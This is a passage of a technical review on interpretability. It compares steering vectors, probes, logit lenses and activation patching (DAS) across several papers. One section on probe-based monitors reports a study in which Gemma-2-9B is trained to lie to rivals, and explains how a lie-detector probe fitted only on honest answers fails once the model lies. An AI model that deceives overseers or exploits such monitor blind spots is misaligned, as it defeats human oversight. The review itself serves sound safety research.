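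Nadaf used a simpler tuned lens that can only rescale and shift each coordinate. It made the answer readable in 1 of 14 pairs (this part of the paper counts 14 unreadable pairs instead of 10), which was first letters on instruct Llama, where the score rose from 4.7% to 12.8%. The restriction makes a failure weaker evidence that the answer is not there, although Nadaf argues that it makes the evidence stronger. If a layer stores the answer in its first coordinate and the unembedding reads the second, rescaling will not reveal it. A full tuned lens might not find the answer either, because it is trained to match the unsteered model's output, which usually isn't the answer.

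A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer found the answer in 5 of the 10 pairs. Nadaf tested the probe on inputs unseen in training and compared it with a control probe trained on shuffled answers, as Hewitt and Liang proposed. The clearest result was for first letters on instruct Gemma, where the probe ranked the right token in its top ten 91% of the time, compared with 35% for the control.

The paper describes the other five pairs as "invisible to every decoder we tried". Three of them are about colours, and the dataset has only about eight, so a probe can get nearly every top-ten answer right by listing them all. The control did this, so the test cannot detect colour information even if it is there. The probe can also miss answers that a simpler readout finds. For capitals on base Gemma, it scored 0% while the logit lens scored 93%. Since most countries have a capital of their own, the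 probe had to produce words it had rarely or never seen as answers in training. That leaves only two pairs as evidence that nothing can be decoded, first letters on base Llama and synonyms on instruct Mistral, and even there a better probe might succeed.

### Steering towards a task or towards an answer

One vector improved the model's answers for many different countries, so it cannot contain the capital of each. At most, it can specify what to do with the country in the prompt, and later layers must then retrieve the capital. The edit should therefore work at layers before the answer becomes readable.

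*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested steering vectors for particular answers. Each vector was the average hidden state over prompts with that answer, minus the average over prompts with other answers. In the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens found few or no answers before layer 17, and the vectors worked best at layers 22 to 24. Adding a "Paris" vector at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", but adding it at layer 13 had no effect.

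Billa also compared up to 24 pairs of possible answers, such as Europe and Asia. In five models, a pair's highest lens accuracy correlated with its largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91. Some of this correlation comes from pairs on which the lens and the steering both failed. Among pairs with lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation was still at least 0.84 in three models, but only about 0.5 in the other two.

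Billa advises against this kind of steering if lens accuracy stays below 5% at every layer. That rule would fail for vectors that carry a task. Nadaf's lens score for colours on base Llama was 2.4%, even counting the top ten tokens, but with the best template a vector raised accuracy to 48%.

Nadaf also applied the lens to the vectors themselves. The top 50 tokens were mostly fragments such as "deo" and "aber". On average, at most 3.5% of them were correct answers to any prompt for the task, even though some of the vectors steered with over 90% accuracy. Nadaf infers that the vectors encode instructions rather than answers. However, *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning (2025)* reports that task vectors often decode to words that are possible answers for the task, especially in GPT-J. Similarly, about 82% of the top tokens for Nadaf's first-letter vectors on base Llama were single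 characters. A vector may therefore carry information about the type of answer, though it cannot contain the answer to each prompt.

### A readout for the task itself

The matching measurement would identify which task a hidden state represents. Han, Song and colleagues (2024) call this task decodability in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. They trained a 12-layer transformer on four variants of a regression problem and tracked how the hidden states at layer 5 separated by variant. Partway through training, the hidden states for one variant had separated from the rest, while those for the other three still overlapped.

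The researchers then replaced these states with the average for another variant. Swaps among the three overlapping variants had little effect, while swaps between them and the separate one sharply increased the model's error. By the end of training, all four variants had separated, and swapping any two increased the error. The distinctions the model used were therefore the ones that could be read at the same layer.

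For pretrained models, Han and colleagues chose tasks with similar inputs, such as finding the first noun or the first adjective in a sentence, and found that higher task decodability predicted better performance. If the inputs differed more, a probe could recognise the task from the kind of words in the prompt. A probe could do this easily in Nadaf's study, where nearly every template names the task.

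The templates also make it less clear what the vectors encode. Prompts with and without examples both contain words such as "capital", so subtracting one average from the other may cancel much of what identifies the task. The difference could be mostly an instruction to answer immediately with a single word, as the examples do. Adding the antonym vector to prompts about capitals would test this. If the model then gave more correct capitals, the vector would encode a style of answer rather than a task. Nadaf transferred vectors only within a task, and used unsteered prompts with and without examples as baselines.

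### Why the vectors transfer between templates

Each task has 56 ordered pairs of different templates, which gives 4,032 pairs across all tasks and models. The vectors mostly transferred well between templates. On base Llama, accuracy for antonyms was 73.8% when the vector came from the same template and 74.4% when it came from another. The largest drop was for Spanish translation, from 83.3% to 65.6%. Transfer between different styles of template, such as a question and a line of code, was no worse than transfer within a style.

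Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors from multiple-choice prompts often failed on open-ended ones. This is compatible with Nadaf's result because all 96 of Nadaf's templates are in English and require the model to write the answer itself rather than choose among options. A vector that prepares the model to write a word would be useful for every template, unlike one that prepares it to choose an answer letter.

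Vectors can still work after a much larger change in the question if the model still has to give a short answer. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, took hidden states from written examples, such as "Greece: Athens", and inserted them into prompts that contained only an image. Idefics2's accuracy over six tasks was 51%, compared with 18% when the written examples were in the prompt.

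Opiełka and colleagues found that their function vectors still grouped by format when the multiple-choice answers were words instead of letters, which seems to count against this explanation. But that test measured how similar the vectors were, not whether they steered the model, and Nadaf found that similarity poorly predicts transfer. The cosine between two templates' vectors explained at most 1.1% of the variance in accuracy beyond what the task explained.

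### When the information is readable first

In Huang and Chang's 12-layer vision transformer, the order is reversed at the summary token. The count could be read from that token by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the last layers. Huang and Chang patched 20 pairs of images. In the early layers, inserting an object's token into an image without that object raised the count from 1 to 2. In another example, an object's token lost its influence from layer 9 on (counting from 0).

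They tentatively suggest that attention is still writing information from the object tokens into the summary token during the middle layers, so later layers could undo a patch to the summary token. The mismatch therefore differs from Nadaf's, because the reading and the edit concern the same variable at the same token, but other tokens still hold the original count. Patching the summary token together with all the object tokens would test this explanation.

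Billa reports a similar order for trained probes, which were more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, although steering worked only in the late ones. But 93% may be no better than guessing. If the probes had to separate the same two groups of prompts that produced the steering vectors, always guessing "no" would be right 98% of the time for prompts about sequences, because only 10 of those 433 prompts had the target answer.

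The order in which reading and editing start to work depends on what each study measured:

| Study | Read | Edited | Where it is readable | Where the edit works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf, Llama | Answer, with the logit lens | Task | Late layers, or none | Around layer 11 of 32 on average |
| Billa, Gemma-2-2B | Answer, with the logit lens | Answer | From layers 17 to 22 of 26 | Best at layers 22 to 24 |
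| Huang and Chang, summary token | Count, with a trained probe | Count | From the middle layers of 12 | Last layers |

### Comparing layers fairly

A single pair of layer numbers can exaggerate the gap between where steering works best and where the answer becomes readable. Nadaf states in the paper's summary that steering works best at layers 2 to 8, while answers become readable at layers 28 to 32. The averages in the appendix are less extreme, with the best layer for steering at about 11 in Llama and 13 in Mistral, which both have 32 layers, and 21 in Gemma, which has 42. Where both layers could be measured, the median gap was 12 layers. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) likewise describes task vectors as most effective in the middle layers. Researchers should report scores at every layer and choose the best layer on separate data, as Luo and colleagues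 did.

The token matters as much as the layer. Hernandez and colleagues could change which capital GPT-J gave for a country by editing layer 3 of 28, because they edited the hidden state at the country's token. Billa's "Paris" vector came from the end of the prompt, where the answer appears in a much later layer. Comparing the two layer numbers without the token positions would wrongly suggest that the models handle places at very different depths.

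Belrose and colleagues compared the lens and the model more directly by measuring how the same edit changed each one's output. At each layer of Pythia 160M, they found the ten directions that most affected the lens and replaced the hidden state's component along them with its value from another text. The resulting changes in the lens's prediction and the model's output agreed more closely at later layers, and more closely for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

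## Variables that can be read but hardly steered

The vectors in *Steerable but Not Decodable* steered models towards answers that the logit lens could not read. Other studies report the reverse, where a probe reads a variable almost perfectly but editing the hidden state hardly changes what the model does. Xun found this at nearly every stage of training, and two other studies found it in a model that screens patient messages and a model that places bets. But in all three studies, the edit may have failed because it was too small, in the wrong direction or at the wrong token.

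### Pushing along a probe's direction during training

Xun used Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints saved throughout training, and tested six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints, from step 1,000 to step 143,000. The tasks fell into four families: a plain contrast between answer formats, the same contrast with distracting cues, prompts whose answer the model would normally assign a low probability, and prompts with interference from a related but wrong pattern.

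For each combination, Xun trained a linear probe to predict a target variable from the hidden state at one site. The score was AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. From step 1,000 onward, the probes scored at least 0.99 on development data at every model size. The models' own answers became reliable much later. In the 12B model, the AUROC of the output scores was 0.52 at step 1,000 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint.

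A probe that does this well so early may be detecting something simple in the wording of the prompts. Untrained networks can also give high probe scores, as they did in the number-base task, but this experiment did not include one for comparison.

The edit is ordinary steering: Xun added λŵ to the hidden state, where ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1 and λ is the strength. The effect e(λ) is the average change in the answer score, which is the logit of the correct token minus the highest other logit. For the matched null, Xun made the same edit with random directions of equal length at the same site, then computed

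z = (e − mean of the random effects) / (standard deviation of the random effects)

Of the 48 combinations of model size and checkpoint, 43 gave a null result, meaning one between −2 and 2. About two of the 48 should fall outside that range by chance, and five did. Four of the five were negative, meaning that pushing towards the answer made it less likely. All four came from the first 2,000 training steps, which is a lot for a period with only 12 combinations, though nobody had predicted it. The fifth, from the 12B model at step 8,000, was positive, but the effect had disappeared by step 16,000.

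Null results from early training are unsurprising, because a model that can't yet do the task has no reason to respond to the variable. The final checkpoints are more informative:

| Pythia model, final checkpoint | AUROC of the model's answers | z for the probe direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.711 | +0.97 |
| 2.8B | 0.968 | −0.56 |
| 6.9B | 0.896 | +0.45 |
| 12B | 0.909 | −0.56 |

The 2.8B model separates the answers almost as well as the probe does, so it must have access to the information. But shifting the hidden state along the probe's direction has no more effect than shifting it along a random one.

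### Is a push of length 1 too small?

Xun explains the null results with two quantities. Headroom, C, is the root-mean-square size of the hidden state's component along ŵ before the edit. Write-in is e(1)/C, the effect of a push of length 1 divided by the headroom. During training, headroom in the 12B model grew from 0.038 to 2.16, while write-in at the final checkpoint was at most 0.11% in the three largest models. Xun concludes that the variable becomes more prominent in the hidden state while later layers use it less and less, and calls the delay between reading and control "lagged coupling".

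These quantities don't fully support that conclusion. Headroom includes any component along ŵ that all the prompts share, so it can grow without the two answers moving further apart. Write-in divides logits by units of hidden state, so the 0.11% is not a proportion. Write-in also falls whenever headroom grows and the effect stays the same.

Headroom is more useful for judging the size of the edit. At step 1,000 in the 12B model, a push of length 1 is 26 times the usual component along ŵ. By the end of training, the same push is less than half the usual component. If the two answers then sit at about +2.16 and −2.16 along ŵ, changing one into the other takes a push of about 4.3.

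Xun replies that the effect stayed flat at every strength tested, and that the random pushes were always as long as the pushes they were compared with. Equal length makes each comparison fair, but it doesn't show what a longer push would do, and the paper never lists the strengths. A large enough push in any direction disturbs the output, so completely flat curves suggest that all the strengths were small.

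A rough calculation gives Xun some support. At the final checkpoint of the 12B model, a push of length 1 changed the answer score by about 0.002 logits. If the effect grew in proportion to the push, a push of length 4.3 would change the score by only about 0.01. The measurement is noisy, since random pushes typically changed the score by 0.033, but even an effect that large would grow to only 0.14. The objection therefore matters mainly if the model responds nonlinearly to larger pushes.

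The noise also weakens the one positive result. No effect in the experiment exceeded 0.016 logits, which is below the noise level for both the 6.9B and the 12B model. Under Xun's rule, effects below the noise level count as unresolved, so the positive result is unresolved too unless the noise was much lower at step 8,000.

The direction may be a bigger problem than the length. When a probe separates its training examples perfectly, many other directions do too, and the fitting method determines which one the probe uses. Sadeghi and Becker note that a logistic probe with little regularisation then tends towards the direction with the widest margin between the classes, which need not be the direction the model moves its hidden states along.

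The choice of direction can matter a lot. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-70B that perfectly separated the points where the model was about to run code from those where it was about to reason. Steering with the probe's direction left an average of 1.235 tool calls per maths problem, while the difference of averages left 0.235. Sometimes the choice hardly matters. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity between the two kinds of direction of 0.99 for compassion in a Llama model and 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model. Xun tested only the probe's direction, so the 43 null results don't rule out an effect along another direction.

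### The preregistered verdict

Xun fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data used to test them. Xun tested whether the variable becomes controllable earlier or later in larger models. The slope was +0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.60 to +0.87, so the data are consistent with either answer. Xun also tested whether progress followed a consistent trend over training. Three of the six model sizes showed one, which left no majority. One of those three qualified only because the upper end of its confidence interval was 5.8 × 10⁻¹² below zero.

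Both verdicts were therefore "indeterminate". Xun drew from the results a sequence in which a variable becomes readable, then shows in the answers and only then becomes steerable, but this sequence has not passed a test as a hypothesis. Xun also reports that reading came first in all 11 "pattern-1" cases, out of 192 cases in total. But the paper defines pattern-1 cases as those whose milestones arrive in the expected order, so the agreement is close to automatic.

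A replication on two sizes of OLMo-2 found smaller effects in the same direction. Xun had decided in advance to call any replication with fewer than three model sizes "weak".

In one check, Xun compared the weights of every checkpoint and found that a widely copied version of Pythia-2.8B had identical weights under different step numbers. Xun switched to an intact version. The same check would be useful to anyone who studies training.

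### Missed hazards in patient messages

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether a readable variable could be used to correct a model's mistakes in medical triage. The model had to classify each of 400 cases as needing action or not. Doctors wrote 200 of the cases, and 132 of these contained a hazard such as a drug interaction or an overdose. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme, and 12 of these contained a hazard.

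Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. A linear probe on its hidden states separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues describe the difference as a 53-percentage-point gap between knowledge and action.

That figure compares two different things, because AUROC measures ranking and 45% is a detection rate at one threshold. A fairer comparison is accuracy over all the cases, which was 96% for the probe and 70% for the model. The 70% is too low, because the researchers counted a detection only if the response contained certain phrases, such as "call your doctor", and so missed advice like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better parser raised the detection rate from 45% to 73%.

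The probe may also be detecting something simpler than medical danger. Its AUROC was already 96% at the earliest layer, where the average over all tokens mostly reflects which words the message contains. The probe could also be using the source of a case. Given the numbers above, a classifier that only recognised whether a doctor had written the case would reach an AUROC of about 83%. Computing the AUROC separately for each source would show how much of the 98.2% depends on this.

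### Four attempts to correct the misses

Basu and colleagues tried four kinds of edit. They tested the first on Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts whose values a user can set directly. They tested the other three on Qwen. The second edit used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses hidden states as a large set of features, only some of which are active at once. This edit set 20 hazard-related features to the levels typical of detected hazards. The third and fourth edits added a vector to the last token's hidden state at layer 22 or 23. The vector was the average state for detected hazards minus the average for missed ones, scaled to length 1 and multiplied by a strength. For the Steerling-8B edit, the table below counts only the cases written by doctors.

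| Edit | Misses corrected | Detections lost | Random control: corrected, lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26, 29 |
| Autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0, 0 |
| Layer 22 vector, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | – |
| Layer 22 vector, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | – |
| Layer 23 vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7, 7 |
| Layer 23 vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | Not run |

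Switching the hazard concepts off worked best, although switching them on should have helped. Editing random concepts worked about as well, so the edit evidently just disturbed the model.

The autoencoder edit changed no classifications, even with random features. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated. The edit may also have been too weak or had no effect on the computation at all. Testing it on a behaviour known to respond to steering would have helped to rule this out.

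The layer 23 vector is the only edit with good evidence of a specific effect. At strength 5 it corrected 10 more misses than it lost detections, while a random vector corrected 3 misses and lost 9 detections. Its results were still improving at strength 10, the highest tested, so it may be able to correct more than 24% of misses. But a vector that simply made the model more likely to recommend urgent care would give the same pattern, and the researchers do not report how many harmless cases the layer 23 vector turned into false alarms.

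The two vector edits targeted a different variable from the one the probe read. The probe separated hazards from harmless cases, whereas the vectors separated detected hazards from missed ones. At layer 23, the cosine similarity between the vector and a direction separating hazards from harmless cases was only 0.50. The probe also used the average hidden state over all tokens in the message, while the vector edits changed only the last token. If information about a hazard is stored at the tokens that describe it, later layers can still use that information after the edit. A more closely matched test would read and edit the same direction at the same tokens.

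In a second medical study, steering is less likely to have failed because the edits were too small. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after a long chain of reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. Liu then tried 29 ways of steering the model on 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved its accuracy. However, in the conditions Liu examined closely, the edits changed 38% to 56% of the answers. The same code also steered refusals successfully.

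Liu found that the direction for these errors largely overlaps with a general direction for correct versus incorrect answers. Deleting it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while deleting random directions raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average. Steering is also difficult because a hidden state that marks an answer as wrong doesn't have to contain the right answer, so pushing it towards "correct" adds no medical information.

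### A framing signal that does not control bets

People tend to take more risk after a loss on paper, such as a fall in the price of shares they still own, than after a loss they have realised by selling. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) looked for this "realization effect" in language models. Across 25 models, the wording of the prompt affected the bets, but realised losses tended to increase the next bet instead of reducing it, as they tend to in people.

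They then computed a direction at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B by averaging the difference between the paper and realised scenarios in 756 matched pairs. In new pairs, the realised version scored higher along this direction 91% of the time. On the prompts that asked for a bet or an investment, it scored higher 81% of the time.

The model was steered by adding the direction to the last token's hidden state on 648 of these prompts. Positive strengths push the model towards "realised" and negative ones towards "paper". For each prompt, the model had to give a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5.

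| Strength | Average change in wager | Average change in risk level |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.80 | +0.094 |
| +50 | +7.24 | +0.013 |
| +75 | +8.21 | −0.025 |
| +100 | +15.24 | −0.050 |
| +150 | +12.80 | −0.080 |

The median change was zero in every case, and the average wager rose with both positive and negative edits. Walsh and Barkett argue that if the edits had only been too weak, the two kinds would still have moved wagers in opposite directions. The negative test is weak support for this argument because it used only one strength, −50. Paper and realised versions of these prompts normally differ by 137 along the direction, so −50 covers about a third of that distance, while +150 covers all of it. The strongest positive edits were therefore not obviously too small, but they changed only one token at one layer, and the main test had no random direction for comparison.

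Steering may have had no effect because Gemma does not base its bets on whether a loss is realised. Within matched pairs, differences along the direction had almost no correlation with differences in the wager (0.07) or the risk level (0.00). In the triage study, by contrast, doctors had established that hazards ought to affect the answer.

Walsh and Barkett tested the direction more directly by asking Gemma to label each scenario as realised or paper. It chose "realised" 14.0% of the time without steering, 19.8% at strength +100 and 12.0% at −100. Both shifts were as expected but small, and the unsteered model was only 52% accurate. Some prompts also contained the instructions twice, so they treat this result as a diagnostic.

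### Syntax probes and grammatical judgements

If models use the grammatical information that probes can recover, models from which probes recover it more accurately might make better grammatical judgements. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe to recover the grammatical links between the words of a sentence. They then took 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, in which one sentence was correct and the other differed in one point of grammar, and measured how often each model gave the correct sentence a higher probability.

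None of the three probes' scores significantly predicted a model's overall accuracy, and the best explained about 5% of the variation. The scores were significantly related to accuracy in only one of 13 areas of grammar, the agreement of words like "himself" with what they refer to. That may be a coincidence, since a control probe trained on word meanings instead of grammar significantly predicted performance on irregular word forms.

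Agarwal and colleagues also checked individual links, such as the one between a subject and its verb. They compared whether the probe found the link with whether the model judged the pair correctly. On three of four difficult sets, the two results matched only 40% to 60% of the time in most models. Two unrelated results that each succeed half the time would match 50% of the time.

The study did not edit any hidden states, so it does not show that models ignore the links. A probe's score depends on both whether a model has the links and how neatly it arranges them, and two models could use the same information in different arrangements. Comparing only 32 models is also a weak test. Still, the result is evidence against using probe scores to rank models' grammatical ability.

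### Why 43 of 48 and 3 of 72 do not conflict

In Xun's experiment, 43 of 48 combinations were readable but did not respond to steering. In Nadaf's, the figure was 3 of 72 (or 8, if one applies the paper's stated rule to its own tables). The two studies used different definitions of both "readable" and "steerable":

| | Xun | Nadaf |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Six sizes at eight stages of training | Six fully trained models |
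| Readout | Trained probe for the target variable | Logit lens for the answer |
| Vector | The probe's direction | Average with worked examples minus average without |
| Length | Fixed at 1 for the main result | Natural length, multiplied by 0.5 to 5 |
| Layer | One site chosen in advance | The best of many |
| Success | A bigger effect than random directions | More than 10% correct answers |

Xun's probes succeeded everywhere, so any variable that steering failed to change counted as readable but not steerable. The logit lens is much more selective, because it finds an answer only if the hidden state is already close to producing it. When the lens ranks an answer in the top ten, the model can often give that answer with little help.

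Nadaf's rule for success makes a mismatch even rarer because it doesn't subtract the model's accuracy without steering. A model that already answers 15% of the questions correctly counts as steerable even if the vector does nothing. The vectors raised average accuracy by 25 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model, so unsteered accuracy doesn't explain most of the successes. But it correlated with steered accuracy at 0.72 to 0.87, so tasks that the lens could read also tended to pass the steering test.

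The two counts therefore measure different things. Xun's shows that a short push along a probe's direction rarely helps, while Nadaf's shows that a tuned task vector usually works when the answer is already close to the output. Testing both vectors with both readouts on the same fully trained models would show which difference matters most. It would also separate the effects of vector and readout from the effect of training, since only 6 of Xun's 48 combinations involve a final checkpoint.

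### Using a probe as a monitor

Basu and colleagues suggest that their probe could flag patient messages for a human to review. The probe could do this even if the model doesn't use the variable, but a flag would then mostly reflect the message rather than the model's decision. The probe already reaches an AUROC of 96% at the earliest layer, so an ordinary text classifier might do the same job. The probe would also need testing on real messages, since the study had only 12 real hazards.

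Predicting when the model itself will fail is harder. A vector separated detected from missed hazards with an AUROC of 81%. Basu and colleagues seem to have built and scored it on the same 144 cases, which would make this figure too high.

Monitors also depend on the examples used to fit them. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained Gemma-2-9B in a game to tell allies the value of a secret bit and rivals the opposite. A probe for the true bit fitted only on conversations with allies scored an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, meaning that it almost always ranked the two values backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the hidden states still contained the true bit.

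With allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the training examples cannot determine which one the probe will track. Similarly, a lie detector fitted only on honest answers could fail when the model lies, and testing it on more honest answers would not reveal the problem. In one version of the game with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were perfect with allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 with rivals.

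Reading a model's hidden states can also help correct it without editing them. Liu trained a probe to predict whether a finished answer was correct. Its AUROC on the test questions was only 0.610, but the best of five standard uncertainty measures scored 0.569. Keeping only the 60% of answers that the probe rated highest raised accuracy by 5.5 points to 72.3%. Having the probe choose among ten answers to each question raised accuracy by 5.3 points without leaving out any questions, but a simple majority vote over the ten answers raised it by 7.4 points.

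## When a successful patch misleads

A successful edit, like a failed one, can mislead. It may change the answer exactly as expected even though the model doesn't normally rely on what the edit changed. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that patching a single direction can work by activating part of a network that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

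### Switching on an unused coordinate

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, (c, d). Coordinate c is 1 or −1 depending on the label, but no later part of the network uses it. Coordinate d affects the output, but it is 0 for every input. Patching either coordinate alone leaves the output unchanged, because c has no effect on it and patching d replaces 0 with 0.

A patch along one direction v (a vector of length 1) changes only the hidden state's component along v:

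h_patched = h + ((h_donor − h)·v)v

Let v be (1, 1)/√2, which mixes the two coordinates c and d. If h = (−1, 0) and the donor state is (1, 0), they differ by √2 along v. The patch therefore adds √2·v = (1, 1) to h, giving (0, 1). The difference in c has changed d from 0 to 1, which changes the output, although d was 0 in both original states.

In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, an input x produces the hidden state (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second coordinate plus the third, so without patching it equals x and comes entirely from the third coordinate. Patching from x = 1 into x = −1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (0, 1, −1), and the output becomes 2 − 1 = 1, the donor's answer. Patching the third coordinate gives the same answer, so we can't tell from the output which patch used the network's normal route.

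### A search for directions that change the answer

Researchers often find directions to patch with distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023. They start with a simple algorithm that the model might follow and choose one of its variables. An invertible matrix W re-expresses the hidden state as z = Wh, and the researchers reserve some coordinates of z for that variable. They then replace those coordinates with the donor's and convert the result back:

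ĥ = W⁻¹[(I − D)Wh + DWh_donor]

D is a matrix that selects the reserved coordinates, and I is the identity matrix. Training adjusts W, but not the model, until the patched model gives the answers the algorithm predicts. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new cases in which the patched model and the algorithm agree. Training rewards any W that produces the predicted answers, including one that works through a route that is normally inactive.

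Makelov and colleagues applied DAS to GPT-2 Small using sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, then say that John gave something to someone, but stop just before the recipient's name. The model correctly continues with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The layer-8 MLP seemed to contribute little. The donor prompts swapped the order of the first two names, so a patch that transfers the position signal should make the model output "John".

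The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. At 100%, the average difference is zero, and at 200% it is fully reversed.

| What the patch replaced | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| DAS direction in the layer-8 MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP state | −8% | 0% |
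| DAS direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP patch depends heavily on a part of the direction that can't affect the output. The MLP's hidden state has 3,072 dimensions, which the output weights map to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect. Removing the direction's component in those dimensions eliminated most of the patch's effect. The residual stream patch kept most of its effect in the corresponding test. Its direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name-copying heads' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors.

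Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed facts in GPT-2 XL, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Patching along DAS directions in the MLPs often worked, but not after they removed the part of each direction that has no effect on the MLP's output. Patching the whole MLP state did almost nothing. This may explain why ROME, which edits facts by changing an MLP's output weights, can work in layers that don't seem to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35, the ROME edit was close to a change in the MLP's state along one direction, and that change also stopped working without the part that has no effect on the MLP's output.

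### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the removal test can reject a valid direction. Their example is the toy network's third coordinate, which does carry the signal. Patching this coordinate from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the output to 5, but patching only the part of its direction that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives 1.8.

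This result depends on how the vector is scaled. Its length is 0.45, but patching along a direction requires a length of 1. After rescaling, the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8), the output is 5, and the valid direction passes. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but here it removes the illusion. The misleading direction also passes, because the output weights in this network read only one direction. The example therefore shows that the test can't distinguish valid from misleading directions in such a small network, but not that the test fails in GPT-2, whose MLP output weights read 768 directions.

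Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. They regard changing only 4.2% of answers as a failure to find any relevant structure, and point out that a logit difference can halve without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components can share a task, so a partial shift from one of them matters. The model originally favoured the right name by about 33 to 1. Reducing the logit difference by 46.7% would lower that to about 6 to 1, which is a real change, but the model would still clearly favour the right name.

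For factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction only has to produce one known answer and probably wouldn't work for other facts. The name experiment avoids this problem because its test sentences had new names, objects and templates.

The two groups largely agree on the measurements. In Wu and colleagues' own runs, DAS changed answers as predicted in 4% of cases with the MLP's state and 70% with the residual stream. Wu and colleagues dispute the word "illusion" because they see such directions as facts about how the network represents its inputs. Still, a direction trained to change an answer can do so in a component that plays little part in the task. The best evidence for this doesn't depend on the removal test. Patching the whole MLP state failed, yet Makelov and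 colleagues found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They consider it unlikely that the trained MLP instead contains two position signals that normally cancel out, because the same would have to be true of every MLP between the heads that send and receive the signal.

### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

DAS normally uses a linear map, but the underlying theory allows any invertible function. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that an unrestricted invertible function can perfectly match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that different inputs never produce the same hidden state, and that every answer is reachable from every layer. It also assumes that the network has room for the algorithm's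 variables in the right order.

Roughly, the map can work as a lookup table. If each hidden state identifies its input, a flexible enough map can store the answer the algorithm would give for each patch, along with a hidden state that produces that answer. The network then matches the algorithm perfectly even if it computes its answers in some other way.

Sutter and colleagues found that patches can succeed even when the model can't do the task. They replaced DAS's linear map with an invertible neural network and tested Pythia models on completing sentences with names. The proposed algorithm had one variable, the order in which the two names appear. The 410M model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. With an eight-layer invertible network, patches were nearly perfectly accurate at every checkpoint, including before training. With the linear map, they came close to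 that accuracy only on the fully trained model.

Flexible maps also hid differences between layers. In a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of inputs are both equal or both unequal, the linear map worked much less well at the third layer than at earlier ones, while the nonlinear map worked almost perfectly at all three. A researcher could conclude from the linear map's results that the third layer no longer represents the variables linearly, but not that the variables are absent.

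These results limit what a successful patch can show about the geometry of a representation. If the search allows only linear maps, its success can't show that the model's computation is organised linearly, because linearity was an assumption of the search. Comparing linear and nonlinear maps doesn't settle the question either, since the more flexible map has an advantage whatever the model does. Sutter and colleagues note that the linear map's accuracy rose with the model's own. This intuitively favours the linear account, but they have no formal argument for that inference.

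The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or that it will work on new cases. The learned nonlinear map failed on test sentences that shared no names with the training sentences. Held-out names are therefore a much better test than new sentences with familiar names. Comparison with an untrained network is also useful. In the Othello experiments, Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe did much worse on an untrained network, so the probe's flexibility alone can't explain how well it predicted the board state from the trained one.

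### Hidden states outside the normal range

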